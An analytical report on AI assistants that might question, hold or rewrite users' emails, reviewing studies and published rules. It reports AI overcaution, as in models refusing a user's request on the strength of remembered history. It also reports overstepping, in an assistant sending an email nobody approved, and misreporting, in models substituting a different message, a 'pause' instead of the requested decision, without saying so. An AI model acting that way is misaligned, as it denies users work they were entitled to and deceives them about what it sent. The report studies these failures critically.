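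In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. A person deciding whether they were right to be angry has even less to check the AI's answer against. However, judging faces is very different from judging one's own past anger, and reconsidering after a second opinion is often sensible.

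A change in someone's standards isn't proof of harm, because good friends change people's standards too. Klenk and Hancock (2019), replying to Susser and colleagues, argue that empirical testing is needed to show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. A fair test of a message guard needs some judgments that the guard hasn't shaped. The operator could record what users want before they first switch it on, let a random share of low-risk messages through without comment, and have outsiders later ask users about messages that did and didn't receive comments. The outsiders should also ask people who switched the guard off, since those who keep it are most likely to approve of it.

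### Remedies and their limits

Disclosure is necessary but offers weak protection. People can't refuse or complain about an influence they don't know exists. Yet warnings did not reduce the shift in opinions on fracking and the death penalty, and they had no reliable effect on people's view of their own quarrels. Röttger and colleagues studied pop-ups with 669 further writers. Some pop-ups warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but these warnings didn't make people edit the AI's text more or choose it less often. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that relying on disclosure leaves victims to defend themselves when regulators should be dealing with the manipulator.

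Showing the original beside the change lets the sender restore a deleted allegation, which a silent rewrite would prevent, but the sender may not look closely. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, the writers changed it only 23% of the time. A program could display an explicit notice of the loss: "This version no longer says that your hours were cut."

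Giving reasons for an intervention helps if they are the real ones. The employee can check a reason such as "You asked me to hold late emails to your manager." But if the company selling the assistant adopted an intervention because it reduced cancellations, a language model can still write a sensible-sounding reason for it, and the employee would have no way to tell that this wasn't the real one.

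Processing drafts on the user's own device, which Forethought recommends where possible, keeps the text off the operator's servers. It offers less protection on a laptop that the employer controls. Even a short usage report, such as "three resignation drafts held this month", could reveal that someone is considering resigning. On-device processing also doesn't remove the operator's incentives, because a program can prompt people repeatedly for the company's benefit without sending their mail anywhere.

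Changing the model itself can reduce distortion. Röttger and colleagues generated several versions of each paragraph and picked the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity by 55%, whereas instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. But writers preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, and a company that competes for users has little reason to accept that loss voluntarily.

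An outside auditor could look for motives that users can't see. The auditor would need to know what the company rewards the system for, which designs it tested, and how often the guard interrupts speakers of different dialects. Testing the system on volunteers' messages or invented ones would avoid exposing other people's drafts. An audit can go out of date quickly, though. Jakesch and colleagues slanted their assistant with a couple of sentences of hidden instructions, and an operator could add something similar the day after the auditor leaves.

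Some conflicts of interest are easier to remove than to audit. The operator could bar the guard from commenting on cancellations, complaints about the operator, and messages to regulators or journalists, unless the user specifically asks for help with them. The guard would miss a few messages that users later regret, but the operator could no longer profit from talking users out of sending such messages.

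## What do current assistants do, and what do their makers require?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules let an assistant question a user's message but not secretly change it or override the user's decision. They give much less guidance on when a question is worth asking. In practice, some assistants have sent messages that nobody approved, and others have withheld ordinary work because of something the user told them earlier.

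### The written rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term wellbeing. If the two conflict over something legal that endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour autonomy. Anthropic lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked as a familiar fault of over-cautious assistants. But it doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and sending a furious resignation at 23:40 could be such an impulse.

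The rules on honesty are firmer. Claude should basically never deceive the people it deals with, even with white lies. It may suggest a safer route to the user's goal, but shouldn't do something other than what the user asked for. If it declines, it should say so openly, though it needn't always explain why. Passing off a deliberately weakened result as a proper attempt counts as dishonesty. When Claude works as an agent, Anthropic wants it to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

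OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

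The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also discusses an angry email, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks only immediate approval, is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants risks paternalism. A user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. OpenAI says that GPT can raise such considerations when appropriate and help the user reflect, but shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's eventual view as "a decision the user has already made".

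That is close to Feinberg's position on voluntary choices, and it answers much of the resignation case. The two companies' rules together imply roughly this:

| What the assistant might do at 23:40 | Position under the rules |
|---|---|
| Soften the email without telling the employee | Not allowed |
| Report the email as sent while holding it | Not allowed |
| Openly refuse to send it | Hard to justify, because resigning is legal and the employee's own decision |
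| Mention a likely regret, then send the email if the employee still wants to | Allowed |
| Raise the matter a second time | Left to judgment |
| Send it without comment | Left to judgment |

The last two rows matter most in practice, and "when appropriate" gives little guidance on them. Mowshowitz also reports a stronger instruction elsewhere in the Spec, that GPT should check when it expects the person might not endorse a request on reflection. An assistant that took this literally would query a large share of late-night messages. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one such example, in which an agent that automatically pays invoices stops to ask when the bank details have changed. Hardly anyone would disagree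 with that, and it doesn't help with an employee whose anger might be justified.

The companies also let users loosen some of the safeguards. The October update moved OpenAI's principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. If someone tells an agent to clear the inbox and stop asking questions, it might therefore do so. This is reasonable for meeting confirmations, but it makes the protection depend on how carefully people word a standing permission.

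Anthropic and OpenAI limit what businesses can do with their models. Anthropic lets a business restrict what Claude does but not turn it against the people using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit instead of for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. A mail company would break these rules if it told either model to mislead customers to stop them cancelling. But the rules apply to models, and much of a message guard is ordinary software, such as a timer that delays every email containing the word "cancel".

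Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI has begun to measure the gap with a set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The rules are therefore good evidence of the standards the companies are willing to be judged by, but weaker evidence of what an assistant will do with a particular email.

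### Permission and second thoughts

Mail products already include most parts of a message guard. In 2023, Microsoft added a coaching tool to Outlook that comments on a draft's tone and clarity when the writer asks. Agents that act on websites commonly stop before consequential steps. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, asked for approval before sending an email or placing an order.

People also create their own safeguards. Caswell (2026), in *This ChatGPT prompt stopped me from sending an angry message*, describes a prompt that slows down emotional reactions before the user replies in an argument, and calls it one of the most useful prompts in regular use. Because users choose to use it, it raises few worries about consent. However, they have to remember to open the chatbot, which is hardest when they are angry.

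An agent's confirmation step can look identical to a reconsideration prompt, but the two have different purposes. The confirmation step is for checking that the agent has authority to act, while the reconsideration prompt is for getting users to consider whether they should act at all. If an employee says "Let my manager know I quit" and the agent writes the email, the agent may have chosen the wrong manager, the wrong last day or a reason the employee never gave. Showing the text and asking "Send this?" lets the employee correct the agent.

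When the employee types the email and presses send, the program has all the authority it needs. It might still check for a mistyped address, but any question about resigning is a reconsideration prompt, even if the designer labels it "Confirm". The label matters because a "yes" to a confirmation calls for a different response than a "yes" to a reconsideration prompt. Once the employee has approved the agent's draft, the agent has permission and should send the email. If it then asks about the rent, it is questioning the employee's judgment and needs the kind of justification discussed earlier for doing that unasked.

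One screen can both show the facts and give advice. For a resignation message, it might show the recipient and the full text, state that the last working day will be 30 June, and add, "You haven't mentioned having another job. Do you want to send this tonight?" This saves a click but makes the answer harder to interpret, because an employee who presses "Send" may have checked only the date or read only the advice. A designer who combines them should keep the facts separate from the advice, and shouldn't record the click as proof that the employee thought about either.

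### The email that nobody approved

Some agents send messages without asking the user to confirm. In August 2026, testers complained about Instinct, an invite-only personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology that connects to a user's mail, calendar, messaging apps and screen. One tester, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote in a public post that Instinct "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first" (quoted in The AI Downside, *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved*, 2026). She disconnected her email from it.

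This is one person's account of one harmless message. It doesn't show how often Instinct did this, or whether the assistant ignored a limit or interpreted its permission more broadly than Stanton did. The second possibility is more worrying for designers because it requires no malfunction. The students who felt "delegation regret" after an agent sent their email had a similar experience, and one of them had even told the agent to send it.

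Stanton concluded, "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." Her reaction makes sense, though it may seem out of proportion to an innocuous email. She had learned that the assistant could send things without asking, and the next email might go to an investor. Users won't necessarily judge an assistant by its average error rate, even if it has earned their trust with 200 correct emails.

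Another tester, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from her Google account but still received a summary of her inbox hours later. The bot told her it had kept the emails in plain text for later searches. A bot's explanation of its own workings isn't always reliable, but the summary shows that some of her mail was still available to the system. The company later told *The Wall Street Journal* it was taking the concerns seriously.

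### When the assistant thinks it knows the user better

Assistants also fail by refusing too much, and memory can make this worse. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, October 2026) reports three studies of what happens when a user's new instruction conflicts with what an assistant has learned about them. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when the assistant lets its accumulated picture of the user override the current instruction without the user's authorisation.

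The first study collected 118 public reports from users, mostly in English. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier requests, noted that several had also been "final", called this procrastination and refused to help. Another assistant brought up a user's remark about sleeping badly when it refused an unrelated technical request. Yang searched for complaints of this kind, so the reports show that this behavior occurs but not how often.

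The second study tested six models. Each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex four months earlier. In some conversations the executive stood by the decision, in some wavered, and in others came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason and asked for a message carrying out the new decision, such as an email offering Alex the job back. Yang ran each of the three types of conversation 15 times per model, for a total of 270 conversations.

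GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. When Yang retested five of the models without the earlier conversation, they wrote the message in all 130 runs. The conversation therefore caused the refusals, rather than a general tendency to refuse requests about rehiring people.

It would be a little harsh to call all of this failure. In 38 of its 41 refusals, Claude withheld the draft and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. A good deputy might also ask "What changed?" if the boss argued one way for an hour and then ordered the opposite. The deputy would write the letter once the boss answered, but the test scored the first reply, before the executive could answer. The stronger criticism is that the models could have written the email and put the question underneath it. When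 the executive later asked for their opinion, nearly all the models gave one based on the conversation, including GPT-5.5, which had already written the email.

Of the 197 messages the models delivered, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, usually an apology or some self-blame. In another test, a founder discussed a stock market flotation with the model, decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained a faithful version of that email. In 45 cases the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing something else, such as a pause or a delay. GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.5 in this test, announced something else in 13 of its 15 responses.

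Under both companies' rules, those 36 emails are worse than the refusals. A founder whose request is refused knows that the board hasn't heard anything, but one who skims a well-written email about "pausing" may not notice that the decision has changed. Both companies have since released newer models, so the ranking could be out of date, but the difference between resisting openly and substituting a different message without saying so will still matter.

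### What people approve

Yang's third study tested what people do with such responses. In July 2026, 360 American adults took part in a scripted exercise about a $10,000 investment in a startup. Each worked with a supposed AI on a letter recommending the startup to other investors, and sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew most of its money. The participants chose to withdraw too and asked the AI for a cancellation letter. Yang had written all the AI's replies in advance and assigned participants to six versions at random:

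| The AI's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent the AI's substitute | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | – | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 47% | – | 53% |
| Questioned it without citing the past | 55% | – | 45% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | – | 39% |
| Openly opposed it, citing the past | 60% | – | 40% |
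| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |

In the last group, the chat showed the full substitute letter, and participants could approve it, ask for changes or hold it. Three-quarters (45 people) approved the letter, which kept the investment they had just asked to cancel. Of those, 11 still said afterwards that their final intention was to cancel. They also rated the AI as no more inclined to question them or change their minds than the AI that had simply obeyed.

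This is evidence against relying on a confirmation screen. At least some of the 11 probably approved the letter without reading it closely, since it did the opposite of what they said they wanted. The other 34 said they ultimately intended to suspend. They may have read the letter and liked the idea, or they may have changed their answer to match what they had already sent. Yang asked only after the letter was sent, so the data can't separate these explanations. The money was also imaginary, so participants had less to lose by reading carelessly.

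Obeying the user didn't always work well either. In the group whose AI simply wrote the cancellation, 26 of 60 people said at the end that they would prefer suspension. Only seven in that group sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation they no longer wanted. One reason may be that the exercise pushed them to cancel. All 360 participants chose full withdrawal, and people with a free choice are rarely so unanimous. The "present intention" that the AI was supposed to respect may therefore have been weaker than a real investor's.

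Repetition is a further problem with real confirmation screens. Suppose an agent sends 40 emails a day and gets one in 500 wrong. The user sees an error about once every two and a half working weeks, and in between gets used to clicking "yes" on several hundred correct emails. Twitter users became less responsive to reconsideration prompts with each one they saw, and there is no obvious reason an agent's requests for permission would hold people's attention better.

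Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people shouldn't have to monitor an AI in detail or correct it routinely, and that a system that needs this would be better replaced or reconfigured. For mail, this suggests asking less often and making each question more specific. An agent could send routine replies under a standing permission and stop to ask before writing to a new recipient, committing money or ending a relationship. Yang recommends that an assistant use a note outside the letter to point out any material departure from the user's instruction, and get explicit approval. A user would be much less likely to miss a note such as "You asked me to cancel. This letter only suspends" than a changed verb in the third paragraph.

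### What a remembered regret is for

Suppose that in March the employee sent the manager an insulting email at midnight and told the assistant the next day, "I wish I'd never sent that." In October, the employee has the resignation ready to send at 23:40. Unlike a tone detector, the assistant has evidence about this particular person that is worth using. The assistant could reasonably write, "In March you regretted a late email to this manager. Send this one now?"

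The memory is much weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because the employee regretted the insults and said nothing about leaving. The assistant's record also probably exaggerates how often the employee regrets things, because people have more reason to discuss a message that went badly than one that went well. In Yang's results, Kimi wrote the requested email in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had been consistent, but in only 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered. An employee who has spent weeks weighing up whether to leave might therefore face more resistance than one who never mentioned it, even though the weeks of thought are a reason to trust the decision.

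OpenAI's new rules on memory handle most of this well. According to KIberblick, GPT should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. So if a user said "I wish I'd never sent that" in March and now says "send it", the assistant may mention the earlier remark but has to follow the instruction.

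In Yang's experiment, just asking people whether they wanted the AI's view cut the share who sent the letter from 88% to 61%, about as much as open opposition did. The extra step probably explains part of this, because participants in that group had to repeat their request or hear the advice before they got a draft. An assistant that puts the question next to a finished email, and leaves the send button working, might discourage fewer people who have made up their minds, but Yang didn't test that arrangement.

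The case would be different if the employee had told the assistant in March, "Next time, make me wait." In Yang's collection, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. The assistant later refused the programmer's request for a complete piece, and the programmer was delighted. That assistant was enforcing the programmer's own rule, whereas the one that diagnosed procrastination had made up a rule from the user's behaviour.

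Memory can also lead an assistant to reveal private information in a message. KIberblick describes an example from the Spec in which a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Likewise, an assistant helping with the resignation shouldn't write that the employee has "thought about this since the incident in March", because the manager would learn something the employee had told only the assistant. If the employee asks it to forget March altogether, GPT must not claim to have done so unless it knows the record is gone, and Vo's inbox summary is a good reason for that rule.

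## How should an assistant choose between sending, asking, holding and blocking?

An assistant should send most messages without comment, because even a good detector will be wrong about most of the messages it flags. It should ask or hold only when regret is likely and serious enough to justify the nuisance, and it should use only interventions it is entitled to use.

### Why most flags are wrong

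Suppose, with invented figures, that a person sends 1,000 messages and would regret five of them. A detector catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995. That gives about 4.5 correct flags and 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The detector still classifies about 95% of all messages correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because 5% of the harmless messages far outnumber the regretted ones.

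The designer can improve these odds by making the detector stricter or by pointing it at fewer messages. For the last row of this table, suppose that all five regretted messages are among the 100 that the person sends late at night to a manager or a former partner:

| Messages checked | Share of harmless messages flagged | Right flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
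| All 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| The 100 late-night ones | 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |

Checking fewer messages helps as much here as making the detector ten times stricter, and it is much easier. Both estimates are a little optimistic, though. A stricter detector usually misses more of the messages that matter, and if it caught only half of them, a third of its flags would be right. The detector may also do worse on late-night messages to a manager, because they resemble one another.

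Waiting for more of the text can also cut false alarms. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026) studies software that predicts whether an online conversation will turn into personal attacks. Existing systems raise an alert as soon as the risk looks high. People given the same task raised far fewer false alarms, because they held back when they expected the tension to subside. When the researchers had their software simulate how a tense conversation might continue, it raised substantially fewer false alarms and its forecasts were no less accurate. An email assistant can do something even simpler and judge only finished drafts, since many people tone down or delete an angry opening themselves.

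### Predicting regret from a message

Software can detect rudeness fairly well, but rudeness doesn't predict regret well. Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2013), in *I Wish I Didn't Say That!*, tried to predict which of 75 million tweets would later be deleted. The deletion rate was 3.73% for English tweets containing a curse word and 3.09% for the rest. If deletion is treated as the sign of regret, a program that flagged every tweet with a curse word would have been wrong about 96% of the time, which is hardly better than flagging tweets at random.

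Human readers also struggle to spot the tweets that people later delete. In *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022) showed annotators 100 deleted tweets, excluding those deleted only to fix a typo, and 100 that had been kept. Most annotators thought the author might regret 16 of the deleted tweets and 6 of the others. Some of the remaining 84 deletions probably had nothing to do with regret, but others may have had a reason that only the author could know.

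Both teams found that information about a tweet's author helped predict deletion more than the tweet's words did. This finding is of limited use, because a program can identify someone who deletes a lot of tweets without being able to predict which ones they will delete.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) measured regret directly, but for time spent on social media rather than for messages. Over a week, 21 people, mostly students, rated 1,445 sessions, each soon after it ended. About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person, so knowing the person isn't enough to predict it.

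The researchers then used phone activity and readings from a cheap smartwatch to predict, before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored between 0.54 and 0.57 for people who weren't in its training data, and 0.74 after training on some of a person's own sessions.

Even 0.74 probably overstates how well the detector works. Only five of the 19 people with usable watch data reached 0.70 on their own data, so the overall figure is probably not a simple average across people. The researchers also split each person's sessions at random, which let the model learn from sessions later on the same day as the one it was predicting. Regret over messages could be even harder to detect. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rarely regretted messaging or posting but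 often regretted scrolling, and the rarer regret is, the larger the share of a detector's flags that are false alarms.

Their best clue to regret was whether a session ran longer than the person had intended, which mattered much more than its length alone. (People reported both afterwards, so one answer may have influenced the other.) An email assistant could similarly compare the draft with what the sender has said they want. If the employee wrote on Monday that they would give notice after the bonus arrives, a resignation on Tuesday night conflicts with that plan however politely they word it.

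### Detecting a hot state

Software could instead look for anger, drunkenness or exhaustion, but these are also hard to detect from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people supplied 729 of their own social media posts and marked each as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. Other people trying to identify those emotions scored about 0.3, and language models from 2024 scored 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and imagined emotions. Current models would probably do better, and telling angry from calm is easier than choosing among 27 emotions, but neither people nor models can detect a feeling that doesn't show in the words. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similarly weak agreement about emotions in customer-service chats, at about 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

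Drunkenness is no easier to detect. *A Computational Approach to Automatic Prediction of Drunk-Texting* (2016) trained software on tweets that their writers had tagged as drunk or sober. On a separate set of 510 tweets, the software was right 64% of the time and human judges 69%. Since 317 of those tweets were sober, a program that labelled every tweet "sober" would have been right 62% of the time. The researchers recommend that a tool for preventing regrettable texts should catch as many drunk messages as possible, even if it makes more mistakes. That may suit a prompt that people can dismiss, but a hold would delay many sober people's messages.

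Other signals may work better than text. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a review of research on using phone data to study health, describes a month-long study of young adults with a history of hazardous drinking. Time of day, day of the week, screen time and the frequency of key presses were all associated with heavy drinking. Google's old default of checking emails on Friday and Saturday nights therefore had some basis, although the sums it set users did not. Recording every key press would be much more intrusive than checking the time, and these associations may not hold for people who drink less.

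### A rule for weighing the costs

Once the assistant has an estimate of the risk, it should intervene only if:

**p × e × L > c + (1 − p) × d**

Here p is the chance that the sender will regret the message, e is the chance that the intervention averts that regret, and L is the loss averted. Weighing against intervention are c, the harm from interrupting the sender, and d, the harm from delaying a message that should go.

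Suppose that a regretted message costs 100 units and an interruption costs 1. A prompt averts regret 17% of the time, borrowing the share of tweets that Twitter's prompt improved or stopped, and causes no further delay. An overnight hold averts it 40% of the time, which is a guess, and costs 5 units whenever the message should have gone. With the two detectors from the first example, the sums come out like this:

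| Intervention | Chance of regret (p) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.08 | 1.36 | 1 | Yes |
| Overnight hold | 0.08 | 3.2 | 5.6 | No |
| Prompt | 0.47 | 7.99 | 1 | Yes |
| Overnight hold | 0.47 | 18.8 | 3.65 | Yes |

When both pass, the assistant should choose the one with the larger net benefit. On these figures, it should send the message without comment if the chance of regret is below about 6%, ask if it is between 6% and 18%, and hold the message if it is above 18%.

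This way of deciding goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Horvitz's program, LookOut, read incoming email in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar unprompted. Asking was less useful than acting when the user wanted a meeting, but less annoying when they didn't, so it was the best choice when the probability was moderate. Message guards need the extra term e because a sender can read a warning and ignore it.

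Users could set LookOut's thresholds themselves, and a message guard should allow this too. Few people could put a number on the harm of a regretted email, but an employee can judge whether averting one regret is worth a given number of prompts or held messages. At p = 0.08, the guard shows about 70 prompts for each regret it averts. At p = 0.47, it holds about five messages for each regret it averts, and nearly three of those five should have gone out immediately.

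The answers depend heavily on rough inputs. If people grow used to prompts and e falls from 0.17 to 0.10, a prompt at p = 0.08 brings a benefit of only 0.8 and is no longer worthwhile. The burden of an interruption also varies, since a fifth prompt in one day is more irritating than the first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits how many times an assistant can interrupt during each task. A mail program could similarly show at most two prompts a week, reserved for the messages where they would do the most good.

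A prompt can also stop messages that should be sent. In Yang's investment exercise, questioning people's decisions greatly reduced the share who sent the letter they had asked for. Suppose a prompt stops one good message in 20, and each good message stopped is a loss of 20 units. Then d is 1 instead of 0, the expected loss at p = 0.08 rises to 1.92, and the prompt is no longer worth using.

For urgent messages, d, the harm of a needless delay, can be very large. At p = 0.47, the overnight hold stops being worthwhile once d exceeds about 34 units, or a third of the harm of a regretted message. Delaying a warning about a drunk driver does far more harm than that, so the assistant should send it even if the wording is certain to embarrass the sender.

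*PRISM* (2026), a system for deciding when an assistant should speak up, uses slower and more expensive reasoning only when a case is close to the threshold for speaking. That would suit email, where most messages are obviously harmless and checking each one thoroughly would waste money.

### Autonomy is not one more cost

A rule like this can justify almost any intervention if the expected benefit is large enough. Suppose a silent rewrite would avert 90% of regrets without interrupting or delaying anybody. At p = 0.08, its expected benefit is 7.2 units and the rule subtracts nothing, so the rewrite scores well above the prompt. A designer could subtract, say, 10 units for violating the sender's autonomy, but the rewrite would pass again if p or L rose enough. The objection is that people have a right to decide what they say, and a large expected benefit shouldn't be enough to override that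 right.

An assistant should first discard every intervention it has no permission for, and only then compare the rest by expected value. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) build their general model of proactive assistants this way in *Proactive Service Agents*. They argue that authorisation "cannot be only a soft penalty" that a big enough benefit outweighs. In their model, doing nothing normally remains an option.

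In their model, only a verified act of consent can add to an assistant's permissions. If an employee chose "wait until morning" at three prompts in a row, the assistant could better predict what the employee wants, but it wouldn't be authorised to hold the fourth email. This rule prevents an assistant from gradually giving itself more power because nobody objects.

Tang and colleagues also exclude any action with too high a chance of severe harm, even if its average result is good. This matters for holds because a hold that usually helps can occasionally cause a disaster. A guard could save 1,000 people from embarrassment and still be unacceptable if it delayed one message about a gas leak. The employee's agreement addresses this risk by letting through any message about someone's safety.

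Permission can't do all the work, however. Nobody asks in advance for a program to block their threats, and the earlier case for a short unrequested hold rested on doubt about whether the sender knew what they were doing. Both need a justification other than consent, and a designer has to write those exceptions down beforehand instead of discovering them whenever the sums look attractive. The following table combines the limits with the rule:

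| Prior request? | Who is at risk? | Can the harm be undone? | Confidence | Most the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Sender | Mostly | Any | Send, perhaps with a small visual cue |
| No | Sender | Hardly | Low | Send |
| No | Sender | Hardly | Moderate | Ask once and follow the answer |
| No | Sender, gravely | Hardly | High, and the sender may not realise the danger | Hold for 10–20 minutes, then ask and follow the answer |
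| Yes, for a hold | Sender | Either | The agreed trigger applies | Hold on the agreed terms |
| Either | Someone else | Hardly | Moderate | Ask |
| Either | Someone else | Hardly | High | Block, and tell the sender |

"Moderate" can mean a fairly low probability, since a prompt may be worthwhile when the chance of regret is only 8%. High confidence about regret will be rare because people and software predict it badly. An assistant is more likely to be confident about something it can check, such as a list of passwords going to an unknown address. Silent rewrites don't appear in the table because no level of risk or confidence makes them acceptable.

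### The resignation email at 23:40

Suppose the employee has never asked for a hold, and the assistant puts the chance of regret at 30%, another invented figure. The employee is the person at risk, and the harm may be hard to undo because the employer could refuse to take them back. Using the earlier figures, an overnight hold has an expected benefit of 12 units and a downside of 4.5, while a prompt has a benefit of 5.1 and a downside of 1. The hold has the larger net benefit, 7.5 units against 4.1, but the assistant has no permission to use it.

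The assistant should therefore show the finished email and ask once, perhaps "Do you want to send this tonight, or look at it again at 8 a.m.?" If the employee chooses tonight, the assistant sends it. Asking has about 3.4 fewer units of expected benefit per email than holding, because it leaves the decision with the employee, and some employees will regret what they sent.

Suppose the employee made the agreement described earlier, which covers late-night messages to the manager about leaving. The assistant holds the email on those terms. It shouldn't estimate the chance of regret again at 23:40 and skip the hold because the email seems reasonable. The employee has already decided which messages to hold, and recalculating would replace their judgment with the program's. Their request is also evidence that regret is likely, because people who ask for such a hold have probably regretted late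 emails before.

### Testing the system

An assistant that always intervenes when it sees a risk can't find out whether its interventions help. Tang and colleagues note that an assistant that stays silent doesn't learn whether the person needed help. The remedy is to skip some prompts at random and compare the outcomes. If the sender requested the hold, the operator must ask first, for instance "May I skip one in ten, to see whether this helps you?" The operator should not experiment on threats or other messages that could endanger somebody.

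Such a trial needs many messages. If senders would regret 8% of flagged messages and a prompt prevents 17% of those regrets, the share falls only to 6.6%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 11,500 flagged messages, each rated by its sender. With the stricter detector, where 47% of flags are right, about 1,200 would be enough. No single user could produce this much data, so the operator would have to pool results from many people who had agreed to take part.

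The operator should collect the ratings days later, because immediate approval can mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that the conversations they had flagged as potentially harmful received above-average thumbs-up rates. Forethought suggests ratings a few days afterwards for its recommender systems, and lists making delayed reviews enjoyable as an unsolved design problem. A few days may not be long enough for messages. Ahmed and colleagues cite research showing that people regret their actions more in the short term but their inaction more in the long run. The employee might be relieved on Friday to have kept the job, but wish six months later that they had left. The operator should ask at both times. It should also survey people who have never used a guard, since a guard can influence what its users come to regret.

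Everyone in the trial should get the same question, such as "Are you glad about how this turned out?" Asking only whether they regret sending a message would leave out people who cancelled a message and wish they hadn't.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret alone. If 70% of people send a message despite a prompt, the prompts may be pointless or the senders may be too angry to listen. Combining overrides with the later ratings helps to separate these explanations:

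| What the sender did after the prompt | Later glad | Later sorry |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the message unchanged | Probably a false alarm | The warning was right but didn't work |
| Cancelled or changed it | The prompt may have helped | The prompt may have done harm |

If many of a guard's results are in the top left, it needs a better detector. If most are in the top right, it needs a better prompt, or the sender might consider a hold. The bottom row is less certain because some people would have changed their minds anyway, and we can only tell how many from the cases where the prompt was randomly omitted.

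The operator should also count wrongly delayed messages and publish the number per 1,000 messages sent, along with the consequences of the delays. An average could hide one missed deadline that mattered more than 50 trivial waits. When comparing two detectors, the operator should set both to catch the same share of regretted messages and see which raises fewer false alarms, as *PRISM* does when reporting its results. *Ask Less, Ask Better* likewise compares assistants that ask the same number of questions, and has people judge how burdensome those questions are, because one difficult question can be more trouble than three easy ones.

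Users' opinions of the warnings are worth collecting, but they can't replace these measures. *Thread With Caution* (2022) tested a tool that warned Reddit users about rising tension while they drafted replies. Users largely found its imperfect estimates reasonable and said they would be willing to use it regularly. But a warning can seem reasonable to someone who would have written a civil reply without it.

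Ahmed and colleagues could predict regret acceptably for only about a quarter of their participants, so a guard should also prove accurate for each user before it interrupts them. LookOut had a mode in which it took no action but could display a small mark whenever it would have acted. With the user's agreement, a message guard could work this way for its first two months and start interrupting only if the user finds its marks accurate enough.
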